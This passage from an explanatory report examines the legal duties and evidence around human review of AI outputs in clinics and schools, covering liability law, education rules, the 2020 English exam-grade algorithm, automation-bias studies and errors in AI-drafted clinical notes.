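A clinician who follows the software's recommendation and approves a blood-pressure refill from the on-screen summary may be sued if the patient's kidneys get worse. She can't defend herself merely by saying that the system recommended it, because the duty of care is her own. It helps her case if most clinicians would also have approved the refill from the summary, but that may not be enough. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the supreme court of Washington state found eye doctors negligent for not giving a younger patient a simple glaucoma test, although their profession didn't routinely give it to patients her age. In England, *Bolitho* (1997) allows a judge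 to reject a professional practice that has no logical basis.

The patient must also show that the clinician would have decided differently after seeing the kidney test, and that this would have prevented the harm. The software's log could help her prove a lack of reasonable care if it records that the clinician approved the refill after four seconds. A clinician who used a well-tested system as intended, with enough time and no sign of a problem, would have a much stronger defense.

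A clinician who overrides the software takes a different risk. If the software was right, the patient's lawyer can point to a dated warning that the clinician dismissed. Disagreeing with software isn't negligent if a competent clinician might have done the same, and a short note of the reasons would help to prove it. But as systems become more accurate, more expert witnesses will probably testify that a competent clinician would have heeded the warning or asked a colleague. Clinicians who expect this may start to follow the software even when they doubt it, and prior review is worth little if the reviewer is afraid to disagree. The protection in AB 2575 would have helped a clinician who overrode the software keep her job, but not win a malpractice case.

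The law is least certain about a clinician who never sees the system's output. She can't have misjudged a refill she didn't know about, but if she agreed to put her name on the prescriptions or to check a sample of them, the patient could accuse her of careless supervision. It is an open question whether a doctor owes a duty of care to a patient she knows only as one of thousands whose prescriptions carry her name.

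That patient would do better to sue the clinic for choosing or running the system badly, or the company that made it. According to GovBuddy's text of AB 2575, California already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient who sues under the directive must prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

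If a clinician saw the output, the maker can also argue that her failure to override it was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the legal link between the maker's fault and the injury. AB 2575 would have removed this defence, while still letting makers and hospitals argue that the clinician shared the blame. The bill was vetoed, so the defence remains available in California. It may often fail, because a maker should foresee that a tired clinician could miss an error, and courts are reluctant to let foreseeable carelessness break the link. But the maker can use this defence only if a clinician was involved, so a company has a legal reason to keep a clinician approving each decision, whether or not she has time to read what she approves.

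## What the law requires in education

Education law mostly governs who may teach a course and who may award a mark, and seldom governs who explains an equation or comments on a draft. The main exception is an American student-aid rule that requires online college courses to offer regular contact with a human instructor.

### Who teaches a community college course

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* has limited AI teaching in the state's community colleges. Each college must require the faculty member who teaches a course to be a person with the qualifications set by state rules. A course may not "use artificial intelligence as the sole source of instruction for students" in place of a faculty member. Faculty members may still use AI to supplement their teaching.

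The bill that State Representative Abdelnasser Rashid filed in January 2025 was broader. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1859* (2025), it would have banned any use of AI in place of a course's primary instructor, but the Senate narrowed it in May by adding the words "sole source". Under the final wording, a college could argue that it complies by having a qualified teacher give a short weekly lecture while a chatbot handles the questions and the marking. The act sets no minimum amount of teaching, though a court might decide that this person doesn't really teach the course.

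The Illinois House Democrats reported that Rashid wanted to keep education "rooted in human interaction" and hoped to extend the rule to universities. State Senator Mike Porfirio said it would also protect teachers' jobs. Representative Paul Jacobs objected in the Washington Examiner's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says* that the bill didn't define AI and that nobody could enforce it. He also thought some students could learn some subjects easily, and more cheaply, from software.

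Jacobs is wrong about the definition, which comes from the Illinois Human Rights Act. His argument about enforcement is stronger, because the act specifies no penalty. Students can still learn from software on their own, but a community college can't offer a course taught only by software.

California's AB 2370, signed in July 2024, is narrower. It requires the *instructor of record*, who is officially responsible for a course, to be a person with the minimum qualifications for faculty, and it doesn't mention AI. According to CalMatters' *AB 2370* (2024), the first version would have barred AI from replacing faculty in teaching and in "regular interaction" with students, and would have allowed AI only as a peripheral tool for tasks such as assessment and tutoring. In April 2024 the bill's author, Sabrina Cervantes, replaced those provisions with the requirement for the instructor of record.

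The California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *AB 2370* (2024) points out that the existing qualifications, typically a master's degree, had never specified that an instructor must be a person. The committee also asked whether colleges and their unions should settle the role of AI between themselves. The Faculty Association of California Community Colleges, which sponsored the bill, argued that learning depends on personal connections and that AI teaching would help colleges cut wages. Senate staff knew of no college that had replaced a teacher with AI. No organisation registered opposition, and no legislator voted against the final bill.

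The Office of Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes promised in *Cervantes Bill to Protect Community College Faculty from Encroachment by Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that qualified humans, not AI, would teach students. The California law guarantees less. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* noted that the law doesn't cover AI grading or tutoring. A qualified person could therefore be listed as the instructor of a course in which software did most of the work. The Illinois law would at least prevent software from doing all the work.

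### Contact as a condition of student aid

An online course run mostly by a chatbot must meet stricter requirements if its students want federal grants or loans. American lawmakers have distrusted distance education since the 1940s, when hundreds of thousands of veterans spent their education benefits on correspondence courses. By one estimate sent to the US Department of Education, only about 10.7% of them finished.

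Federal law now distinguishes *distance education* from correspondence courses, and the University of Michigan explains that typically only the first qualifies for aid. To count as distance education, a course must support "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors. The regulation, in eCFR's *§ 600.2 Definitions*, defines an instructor as an individual who is responsible for delivering course content and who has the qualifications required by the college's accrediting agency. Interaction is substantive if it engages students in teaching, learning and assessment, and includes at least two of the following:

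- direct instruction, which the department takes to mean live teaching, according to WCET's *What is “Regular and Substantive Interaction”?*
- assessing a student's coursework or giving feedback on it
- giving information or answering questions about the course content
- leading a group discussion of the content
- other teaching activities that the accrediting agency has approved.

For the interaction to be regular, the college must schedule predictable opportunities for it, monitor how each student is doing, and make an instructor responsible for stepping in promptly when the student needs or asks for help.

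When the department wrote this definition in 2020, a commenter asked whether a college could satisfy it with software that assessed students and answered their questions. The department replied in the Federal Register (2020) that only qualified individuals can provide the required interaction. Working with AI counts as "academic engagement", a broader category that includes handing in an assignment, but not as interaction with an instructor. The definition still required an individual in June 2026.

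This is the closest any of these education laws comes to requiring human contact, but it guarantees only the opportunity for it. An instructor's online question session every second Tuesday would count even if nobody came. Answering every email within an hour would not be enough if the college left it to students to write first. The department sets no minimum number of hours. It lets colleges use software to identify struggling students, as long as an instructor then offers help.

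The rule doesn't specify how much of a comment the instructor must write. Suppose Swanson, the engineering teacher who built his own marking tool, had used it in an online college course. The comments it sent before he had seen them would not have counted as his feedback. Comments he had read and approved probably would have, although the department has not addressed that case.

A college that breaks the rule can face large fines and orders to repay student aid, according to *Teaching in a Jetsons World* (2024) from WCET, an American association for online higher education. A college can also lose its eligibility for aid if more than half of its courses are correspondence courses or more than half of its students are correspondence students.

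Mackie (2026), in *Education Department Finalizes AI Priorities*, reports that the same department's final policy promotes AI for tutoring and student support, including for students with disabilities and those below grade level. The two policies are compatible because a college may give its online students an AI tutor as well as an instructor, but time with the tutor doesn't reduce the instructor's obligations to those students.

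### Decisions about students in the EU

The EU AI Act is more concerned with decisions about students than with teaching. It treats AI as high-risk when its intended use in education is:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or training course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers what they learn next
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can enter
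- monitoring students during tests and detecting forbidden behaviour.

An essay-scoring engine falls into the second group. A school's maths program that measures a pupil's progress and picks the next exercise probably does too. A chatbot that only explains photosynthesis when asked is probably outside the list.

The Act makes an exception for systems that do only minor or preparatory work. It gives the example of software that checks a teacher's finished marks against the teacher's usual pattern and flags any that look inconsistent. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so many programs that predict who will drop out would not qualify.

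The design and oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 will apply to these uses from 2 December 2027. As in health care, they won't require anyone to approve each result. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, adds that a system on the market by that date is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private college could therefore keep using an older admissions program unchanged without having any of these duties.

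Since February 2025, the Act has banned schools and universities from using AI to infer students' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A tutoring program may detect that a pupil has typed "I hate this", but it may not analyse webcam video of him for signs of frustration.

### The 2020 exam grades in England

In August 2020, hundreds of thousands of students in England received A-level grades calculated by a formula. A-levels are the exams that most English universities use to select students. The formula used ordinary statistics, not AI, but the case shows what can happen when nobody judges each result individually.

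In March, the government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and it wanted grades to stay in line with earlier years. Teachers sent the exam boards the grade they thought each student would have achieved. They also ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

Overall, the teachers' grades were far more generous than past results. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had therefore designed a model that set most of them aside. The model started from the distribution of grades that each school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years, and adjusted it for the current and earlier students' results in previous exams. It then assigned the resulting grades to students in rank order.

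Suppose a school enters 20 students for history, and in past years 10% of its history students got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. If the adjustment changes nothing, the school gets two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. A student whose teacher expected her to get an A but ranked her third receives a B. The formula does not use her essays, so nothing she wrote could have changed the result.

The model treated small groups differently because a few past results are weak evidence of how the next student will do. Where a school had five or fewer students in a subject, the teachers' grades generally stood, and in groups of up to about 15 they still counted to some extent. This was statistically sensible, but it favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes.

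On 13 August about 39% of the A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade. Some students lost university places. Students couldn't appeal against their teacher's ranking, and a school could appeal only on limited grounds, such as an error in the data. Ministers promised that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, after protests and threats of legal action, the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula. Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

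Article 22 of the GDPR, which then applied in the UK, covered these decisions only if software alone had made them. Ofqual maintained that it had not, because teachers and exam board staff took part. Teachers had judged each student when they ranked the class, but nobody checked whether each student deserved the grade the software then assigned. The government reversed its policy before any court decided the question.

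Teachers' grades were unfair in other ways. Results rose well above those of earlier years, and students with cautious teachers got lower grades than equally good students with optimistic ones. The formula was partly meant to prevent this, and it kept national results steady. But many individual grades could be wrong even when the national results looked right, and students had no effective way to show that their own grade was wrong.

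### Ofqual's rule on AI marking

Ofqual banned the use of AI as the sole marker in a letter to exam boards in September 2023. It did so because its rules require marking decisions to be based on human judgement, and because AI marks might be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain (Ofqual, 2024). Ofqual called the ban a precaution in a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year.

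In January 2026 Ofqual judged AI promising for training markers and checking their work, but "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking. It updated its policy in July 2026 but said its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice on the website of BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children.

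The rule also covers coursework that schools mark towards a qualification, as Gateway Qualifications tells the schools and colleges it works with. Ofqual took a similar view of exam supervision in December 2023, when it told exam boards that using AI as the only remote invigilator is unlikely to comply.

How much human involvement Ofqual's rule requires depends on the word "sole". An examiner who sees the engine's mark, skims the essay and agrees has taken part in the decision, and the rule alone doesn't specify how carefully she must read. Ofqual doesn't count computer marking as AI if it follows a scheme set entirely by human experts, because it can't adapt beyond that scheme. By the same test, the 2020 formula wasn't AI either. The requirement for human judgement is therefore a more useful protection than a ban aimed only at AI, which would not have stopped the formula.

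US federal law has no such rule for state tests. In Texas, a scoring engine's result can stand unless someone asks for a person to rescore the answer. Ofqual doesn't regulate university degrees or teachers' ordinary marking.

### A school's duty of care

Schools must take reasonable care of their pupils' safety. English courts traditionally held teachers to the standard of a careful parent, and now also expect the skill of a competent teacher. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld damages for a woman after an educational psychologist failed to identify her dyslexia when she was at school. The judges accepted that teachers can also owe pupils a duty of care in their education.

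American courts have mostly rejected claims that a school taught a pupil badly. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a California appeal court ruled against a young man who had finished high school with the reading level of a ten-year-old. The judges saw no workable standard for competent teaching and too many other possible causes of failure. Courts would probably also reject a claim from a pupil whom a tutoring program taught badly. American schools can still be liable for careless supervision that leads to physical injury.

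A school may also remain responsible for work it hands to others. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractors' negligence, because the lesson was part of the schooling it had undertaken to provide. A school that replaces some lessons with a company's tutoring software might be liable in the same way. No court has decided such a case, and a pupil would still have to prove that somebody at the company or the school was careless.

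A school's duty of care is most likely to require human involvement when a pupil is in danger. Suppose a 13-year-old tells her school's maths tutoring chatbot that she is afraid to go home. A teacher who heard this would have to act. Every US state requires teachers to report suspected abuse, and official guidance in England tells school staff to raise such concerns with a designated colleague. The chatbot has no duty of its own, but a school that gives pupils a program they may confide in, without arranging for someone to see alarming messages, would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

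### Tutoring at home and comments in class

If the same girl's parents had bought the program themselves, the school's duty would probably not cover what she typed into it at home. Consumer and privacy law would apply to the company, but neither generally requires a teacher to read the conversations. In England private tutors don't need a teaching licence, so software can replace one without removing a professional the law requires. The EU's list doesn't clearly cover such products either, because its wording on learning outcomes refers to educational institutions.

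Ordinary feedback at school is nearly as free of rules. Returning comments that Swanson had not read may have conflicted with a school district's policy, but no general American law requires a teacher to read or write the comments on homework. A teacher in England could use a similar tool for practice essays without breaching Ofqual's rule, because the marks don't count towards a qualification.

Lawmakers have some reason not to regulate small automated decisions in the classroom. A bad comment on a draft usually does little harm, and the teacher can correct it the next day. But small decisions can add up. A program that keeps giving a pupil easy exercises may leave him unprepared for the advanced class, even if no single exercise was important enough to need a person's approval. The EU Act partly covers this problem by including software that steers what students learn next. The Illinois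 and California college laws don't apply to schools.

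## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

The argument for prior review assumes that a professional who reads a system's output will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors faulty output, and the doctors often missed the errors. How much this matters for an ordinary clinic or school depends partly on why the doctors missed them.

### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

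In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to answer 18 messages from fictitious patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit or send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One got a drug's name wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

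Twenty doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient portal messages, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

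The study was small, and no real patient depended on the answers. Nobody answered the same messages without a draft, so some of these doctors might have missed the blood clot anyway. But a doctor who writes her own reply to the parent first has to decide what might be wrong with the child, a step the draft let these doctors skip.

### Following a wrong answer

The usual explanation for why reviewers miss the system's errors is automation bias, or undue deference to the software. If this explanation is correct, people should do worse with a wrong suggestion than with no suggestion.

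*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many more AI errors than a clinic would see.

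More experienced reviewers are somewhat better at catching errors. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

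Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They were given six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice or ignore it. One group got the model's ordinary advice, while the other got advice with serious errors that the researchers had added to three of the cases. Sánchez reports that the doctors with the faulty advice reasoned less accurately. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial shows that the training wasn't enough to prevent the problem, but not whether it helped.

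Doctors defer to advice from people as well as from AI systems. The same bad advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. A doctor may therefore be as inclined to approve a pharmacy technician's refills as an automated system's.

### Errors that read well

Language models write fluently, so a wrong answer can look as competent as a right one. Biro's results only partly fit the idea that fluency is the main reason reviewers miss errors. If it were, reviewers would mostly miss errors that aren't visible in the text, such as a question the draft should have asked. Fifteen of the 20 doctors did miss the ketoacidosis, where the draft read like sensible advice about a stomach virus. But at least 13 also missed the wrong drug name, which was visible in the draft, so some of them were probably not reading closely.

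A popular remedy is to have the system explain its answers, though an explanation is just additional fluent text from the same system. In a test described in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors saw a model's answer first and its reasoning later. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect of misleading answers, but the estimates were very imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes more generally that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

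### Rare errors and short reviews

A reviewer who has read 200 good drafts in a row will expect the next one to be good and check it less carefully. Biro's team suspected that reviewers had become less vigilant in this way within 18 messages. If they are right, improving a system makes its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

The experiments are hard to apply to everyday work. About 22% of Biro's drafts were faulty, as were 30% of Dratsch's later suggestions and half of the cases in one group of the ChatGPT trial. Errors in a good refill system would be much rarer, so reviewers might be less alert. But doctors may take more care over a real patient than a fictitious one. A clinic that wants to know how many errors its own reviewers catch will have to measure it.

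Time pressure probably also affects how many errors reviewers catch, although none of these experiments compared hurried with unhurried reviewers. A nurse who has to check 400 renewals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. That may be enough to read a summary, but hardly enough to open the patient's record and look for something the summary leaves out.

AI can also give reviewers more to read. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the New York health system whose staff used about a fifth of their AI-drafted replies generated a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, which found that AI drafts were often too long, left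 out follow-up questions, and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also get worse at the task itself if software has been doing it for them. The decline would take months to appear, so a one-day experiment can't detect it.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. In procedures done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

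That is a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Because doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, the drop could reflect different patients or some other change over those months. Sánchez treats it as an early warning, since no other study in his review measured loss of skill directly.

In a randomised trial with 685 patients, using the software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss of skill would matter when the software is off or misses something the reviewer is supposed to catch. A hospital that tests its reviewers only in the first month of use may get a better result than it would two years later.

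### Corrections that made the answer worse

Reviewers can also make a good answer worse. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google's Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) found signs of this when they tested an arrangement close to prior review. Their system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but gives no individual medical advice. It then writes a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads all of this with the transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or arranges a further consultation.

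Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison with the AI, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants carried out the same interviews under the same rules. Experienced doctors then reviewed every case without knowing whether a person or the AI had prepared it. The researchers told the reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the outcome.

On average, these doctors judged that 40% of the sections needed changes that were probably clinically relevant. But independent doctors who rated the diagnoses before and after review found that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits by the same reviewers improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases.

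This is partly because g-AMIE's first diagnosis was already right in about 82% of cases, which left less room for improvement. The reviewers also did useful work that a diagnosis rating doesn't measure, such as adding advice to seek urgent care and removing invented details. They were new to the arrangement, and Google was testing its own product on actors. Still, the result counts against the assumption that an experienced doctor's changes must be improvements.

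Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a case than doctors in an earlier Google study spent on a full text consultation. That could justify the arrangement for a clinic with too few doctors, even if the edits added little.

### Teaching assistants who judged first

The most encouraging evidence comes from an economics course at the University of Michigan. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested an AI program called FeedbackWriter with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in early 2025. Students wrote two essays and revised each after a teaching assistant commented on it. Each teaching assistant used the program for one essay but not the other, in random order.

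For each item on the marking rubric, FeedbackWriter highlights the sentences that seem relevant, assesses whether the essay meets the criterion, and suggests a comment. The assistant can accept, edit or reject all of this. The comment box starts empty, and the student receives only what the assistant puts in it.

With the AI's help, the students' revised essays scored about five percentage points higher, or half a standard deviation. Students did no better on a later test of the same economics material, and the assistants saved no time. The essay scores should be treated with some caution because the researchers marked the essays with the same model and method that had produced the suggestions. Essays revised to suit the way the AI applies the rubric would tend to score well.

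The assistants overturned 11.3% of the AI's judgements. *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential* (France, 2026), the university's own account, presents these corrections as a sign of how important oversight is. They show that the assistants were willing to disagree with the AI, but not how many errors the assistants missed, because nobody had planted any.

A human expert who checked the AI's marking of 60 essays disagreed with 15.4% of its judgements. If the AI was equally accurate on the essays that the assistants saw, they corrected at most about three-quarters of its errors. This estimate is rough, because the expert may sometimes have been wrong and the two sets of essays differed, but it suggests that the assistants may have done much better than Biro's doctors, who caught a third of errors.

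There are several possible reasons. In interviews, the assistants said they formed their own judgement before looking at the AI's, though nobody checked whether they always did. They used the AI's judgements to set scores, so an uncorrected error could affect a score. Errors were also common enough that the assistants made nearly three corrections per essay, which regularly reminded them that the AI could be wrong.

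On first drafts, corrections fell from 4.7 per essay in the first assignment to 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics. This seems more likely than growing trust in the software, because a different group of assistants used it for the second assignment.

Assistants with the AI also gave more consistent scores than those without it. The AI may have helped them apply the rubric properly, or it may have pulled them towards the same score. Williamson worries about the second effect in examiners who see an engine's mark first. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to give teachers essays with AI marks known to be wrong and see which marks they change.

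### When review barely changes the error rate

Suppose a system produces 1,000 refills or marks, and 40 of them (4%) are wrong. Reviewers correct a third of the errors, about 13, and leave 27. They also wrongly change 1% of the 960 correct outputs, which adds nearly 10 new errors. The total is then about 36 errors, or 3.6%. If each review takes one minute, reviewing all the outputs takes almost 17 hours and reduces the total by about four errors.

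In general, if a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers correct a share *c* of the errors and spoil a share *w* of the sound outputs, the share left wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Review lowers the error rate only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*. With the figures above, the break-even point is an error rate of about 2.9%. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewers raise the error rate to about 1.7%. So if software improves while the quality of review stays the same, reviewers eventually introduce more errors than they correct.

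If better reviewers caught 80% of the errors and introduced errors into only 0.2% of the correct outputs, the error rate would fall from the original 4% to 1%.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it counts all errors equally. Catching one missed blood clot outweighs many clumsy rewordings. If the ten spoiled refills are unnecessary refusals that a phone call can fix, and the 13 corrected ones would have harmed someone, the review was worthwhile. A clinic needs to know which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many.

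### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can cause harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these rules require. The rules therefore make officials and the public less worried about an algorithm's harms without removing them. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check its decisions, and avoid responsibility when the algorithm goes wrong. Green accepts that effective oversight might be a reasonable compromise between an algorithm's benefits and its risks, but he objects to relying on oversight that doesn't work.

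Some recent rules on health software fit Green's description, although he wrote about government algorithms before today's language models existed. California's AB 3030 exempts reviewed messages from its AI disclosure requirement, so Biro's doctors could have sent most of the faulty drafts to real patients without saying that AI had written them. Utah's officials defended the refill pilot by noting that doctors approved every renewal, but nobody had yet tested how many bad renewals those doctors would catch.

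However, his first claim is too strong if it means people can't oversee software at all. Biro's doctors caught some errors, and the teaching assistants probably caught a good many. The second claim depends on whether, without the rule, an agency that can't point to a human reviewer would drop a bad system or run it with nobody checking. Utah's first phase at least produces a record of disagreements that the state can study before doctors reduce their role.

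Green's argument shifts the burden of proof to the organisation. If it relies on reviewers to make its software safe, it should be able to show that they do.

### Conditions for better review

Reviewers are least likely to be swayed by a suggestion if they decide before seeing it. A clinician could open the patient's record and decide on the refill, then compare her answer with the software's. An examiner could mark the essay without seeing the engine's mark. This takes as much work as having no software, so few organisations will do it for every case. They could do it for the riskiest cases and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would also show how often reviewers who see the software's answer first are just going along with it. In Utah's refill pilot, some of the agreement between doctors and software may likewise be deference, unless the doctors decided first.

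Reviewers also need time, and how much depends on the task. The expert who checked each of the 60 economics essays against 35 criteria took more than 13 hours, or about 13 minutes an essay. An assistant with two minutes per essay could not have checked the AI's work to that standard.

Evidence helps when the reviewer can check it easily. FeedbackWriter highlights the sentences behind each judgement, so an assistant can read them and disagree. In breast screening, a radiologist can similarly look again at the area the software has marked. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two humans. It also cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancers found between screenings were no more common.

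Doctors gained much less in an older trial of written cases, where GPT-4 offered them whole diagnoses. They scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one, so the doctors couldn't easily tell when to accept the model's advice. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

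A clinic can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their ordinary queue, as Biro's team did. The planted cases need a safeguard to stop them from reaching a patient or a student. They would also keep reviewers alert, because errors would no longer be so rare. The clinic would need a fair number of them, because if reviewers catch 10 out of 30, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Sánchez also proposes tracking how often clinicians override the software and testing their skills without it. Both need study first, because a low override rate could mean either good software or inattentive reviewers.

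Finally, a reviewer must be free to say no. That freedom is necessary, but Biro's doctors had it and still sent the faulty drafts.

### What a duty to review should require

This evidence should trouble people who support prior review for the sake of accuracy. It supports a more demanding duty to review in a way that catches errors, not a rule under which a professional glances at each output and signs. Most of that duty has to fall on the employer, because a nurse can't set her own caseload, choose what the screen shows her or plant test cases in her own queue. If the hospital controls all of these and never measures how well her review works, her signature mainly determines who is blamed for errors.

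Even a careless review gives the patient someone to hold to account. But a patient who hears that a doctor reviewed her refill will probably think the review made it safer. If the clinic has no evidence of that, it should tell her only that the doctor is responsible.

The evidence also does not show that software should act alone. A doctor who checks a sample of refills afterward can still be swayed by the software's decision. The comparison should cover whole arrangements, including a professional working without AI, who also makes mistakes. In Sweden, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, even though other experiments show that AI can mislead radiologists.

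A clinic may do better by reviewing fewer cases more carefully. Suppose it has 500 minutes for the 1,000 refills in the example. It can give each refill 30 seconds and catch 13 of the 40 errors, or give five minutes to each of the 100 riskiest. If those 100 contain 20 of the errors and careful reviewers catch 80% of them, the clinic corrects 16 errors and introduces about one new one instead of ten. The final error rate is then 2.5%, compared with 3.6%. This works only if the clinic can tell which refills are risky, and it would have to stop telling the other 900 patients that a doctor had reviewed theirs.

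## Faulty data and the duty to report errors

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad refill if the patient's record is wrong. In many clinics, software now writes part of that record. An *AI scribe* drafts the clinical note from the conversation during a visit, and the doctor should read, correct and sign it. If the doctor misses an error, the next clinician will probably take it as fact, and any other software that uses the record will probably process it as correct.

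### One remark at a visit

Suppose the woman with the blood-pressure tablets sees her own doctor a few days before she needs the refill. She mentions that the hospital took blood last month, and he says he will ask for the results. The scribe leaves this out of its draft. The doctor has another patient waiting and signs the note without noticing the omission.

Nobody requests the results. The refill system, which this time can read the clinic's full record, finds no mention of a blood test and proposes refilling the prescription for another 90 days. A conscientious reviewer checks the record and finds no mention either. Later, another program summarises the record for a specialist. The note, the refill and the summary agree only because they all rest on the same faulty draft.

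Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, warn that errors in a signed note can spread when people and programs copy it into later notes, summarise it in referrals, turn it into billing codes or feed it to other AI tools. Omissions worry them most because nothing in the note shows that something is missing. They have no data on how often errors spread this way and call for studies that track errors after the doctor signs.

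Long before AI, doctors spread errors by copying old text into new notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied text in emergency notes written with AI, but didn't check the notes' accuracy. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* suggests that AI errors may be more uniform than doctors' own and harder to spot. Another program may also miss them, since leading language models tend to accept and elaborate on false medical claims written in a confident clinical style, according to *A prebill control plane for record integrity*.

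### How often the notes are wrong

The most detailed count comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Three commercial scribes produced 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. One AI model proposed possible errors, two models tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one proposed error was not refuted.

Some errors were omissions. One patient answered the question about allergies, but the note recorded a new prescription without any allergy status. Other errors were inventions, such as a physical examination during a telephone call. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

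Scribes also attribute facts to the wrong person. One note in the same study recorded that the patient's mother had cancer, when it was the grandmother who had it. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss someone else's chemotherapy, and the scribe included it in the patient's note.

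Fox and colleagues gave the scribes no patient records, so the one-in-three figure includes errors in which the software made up names and dates that a clinic's system would have supplied. Without those errors the rate is 24.8%. The rate depends far more on the standard of proof. On a sample of the proposed errors, one model accepted 9.3% under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Two clinicians, one of them an author, upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they checked, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates mixed in among them to be real errors. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check.

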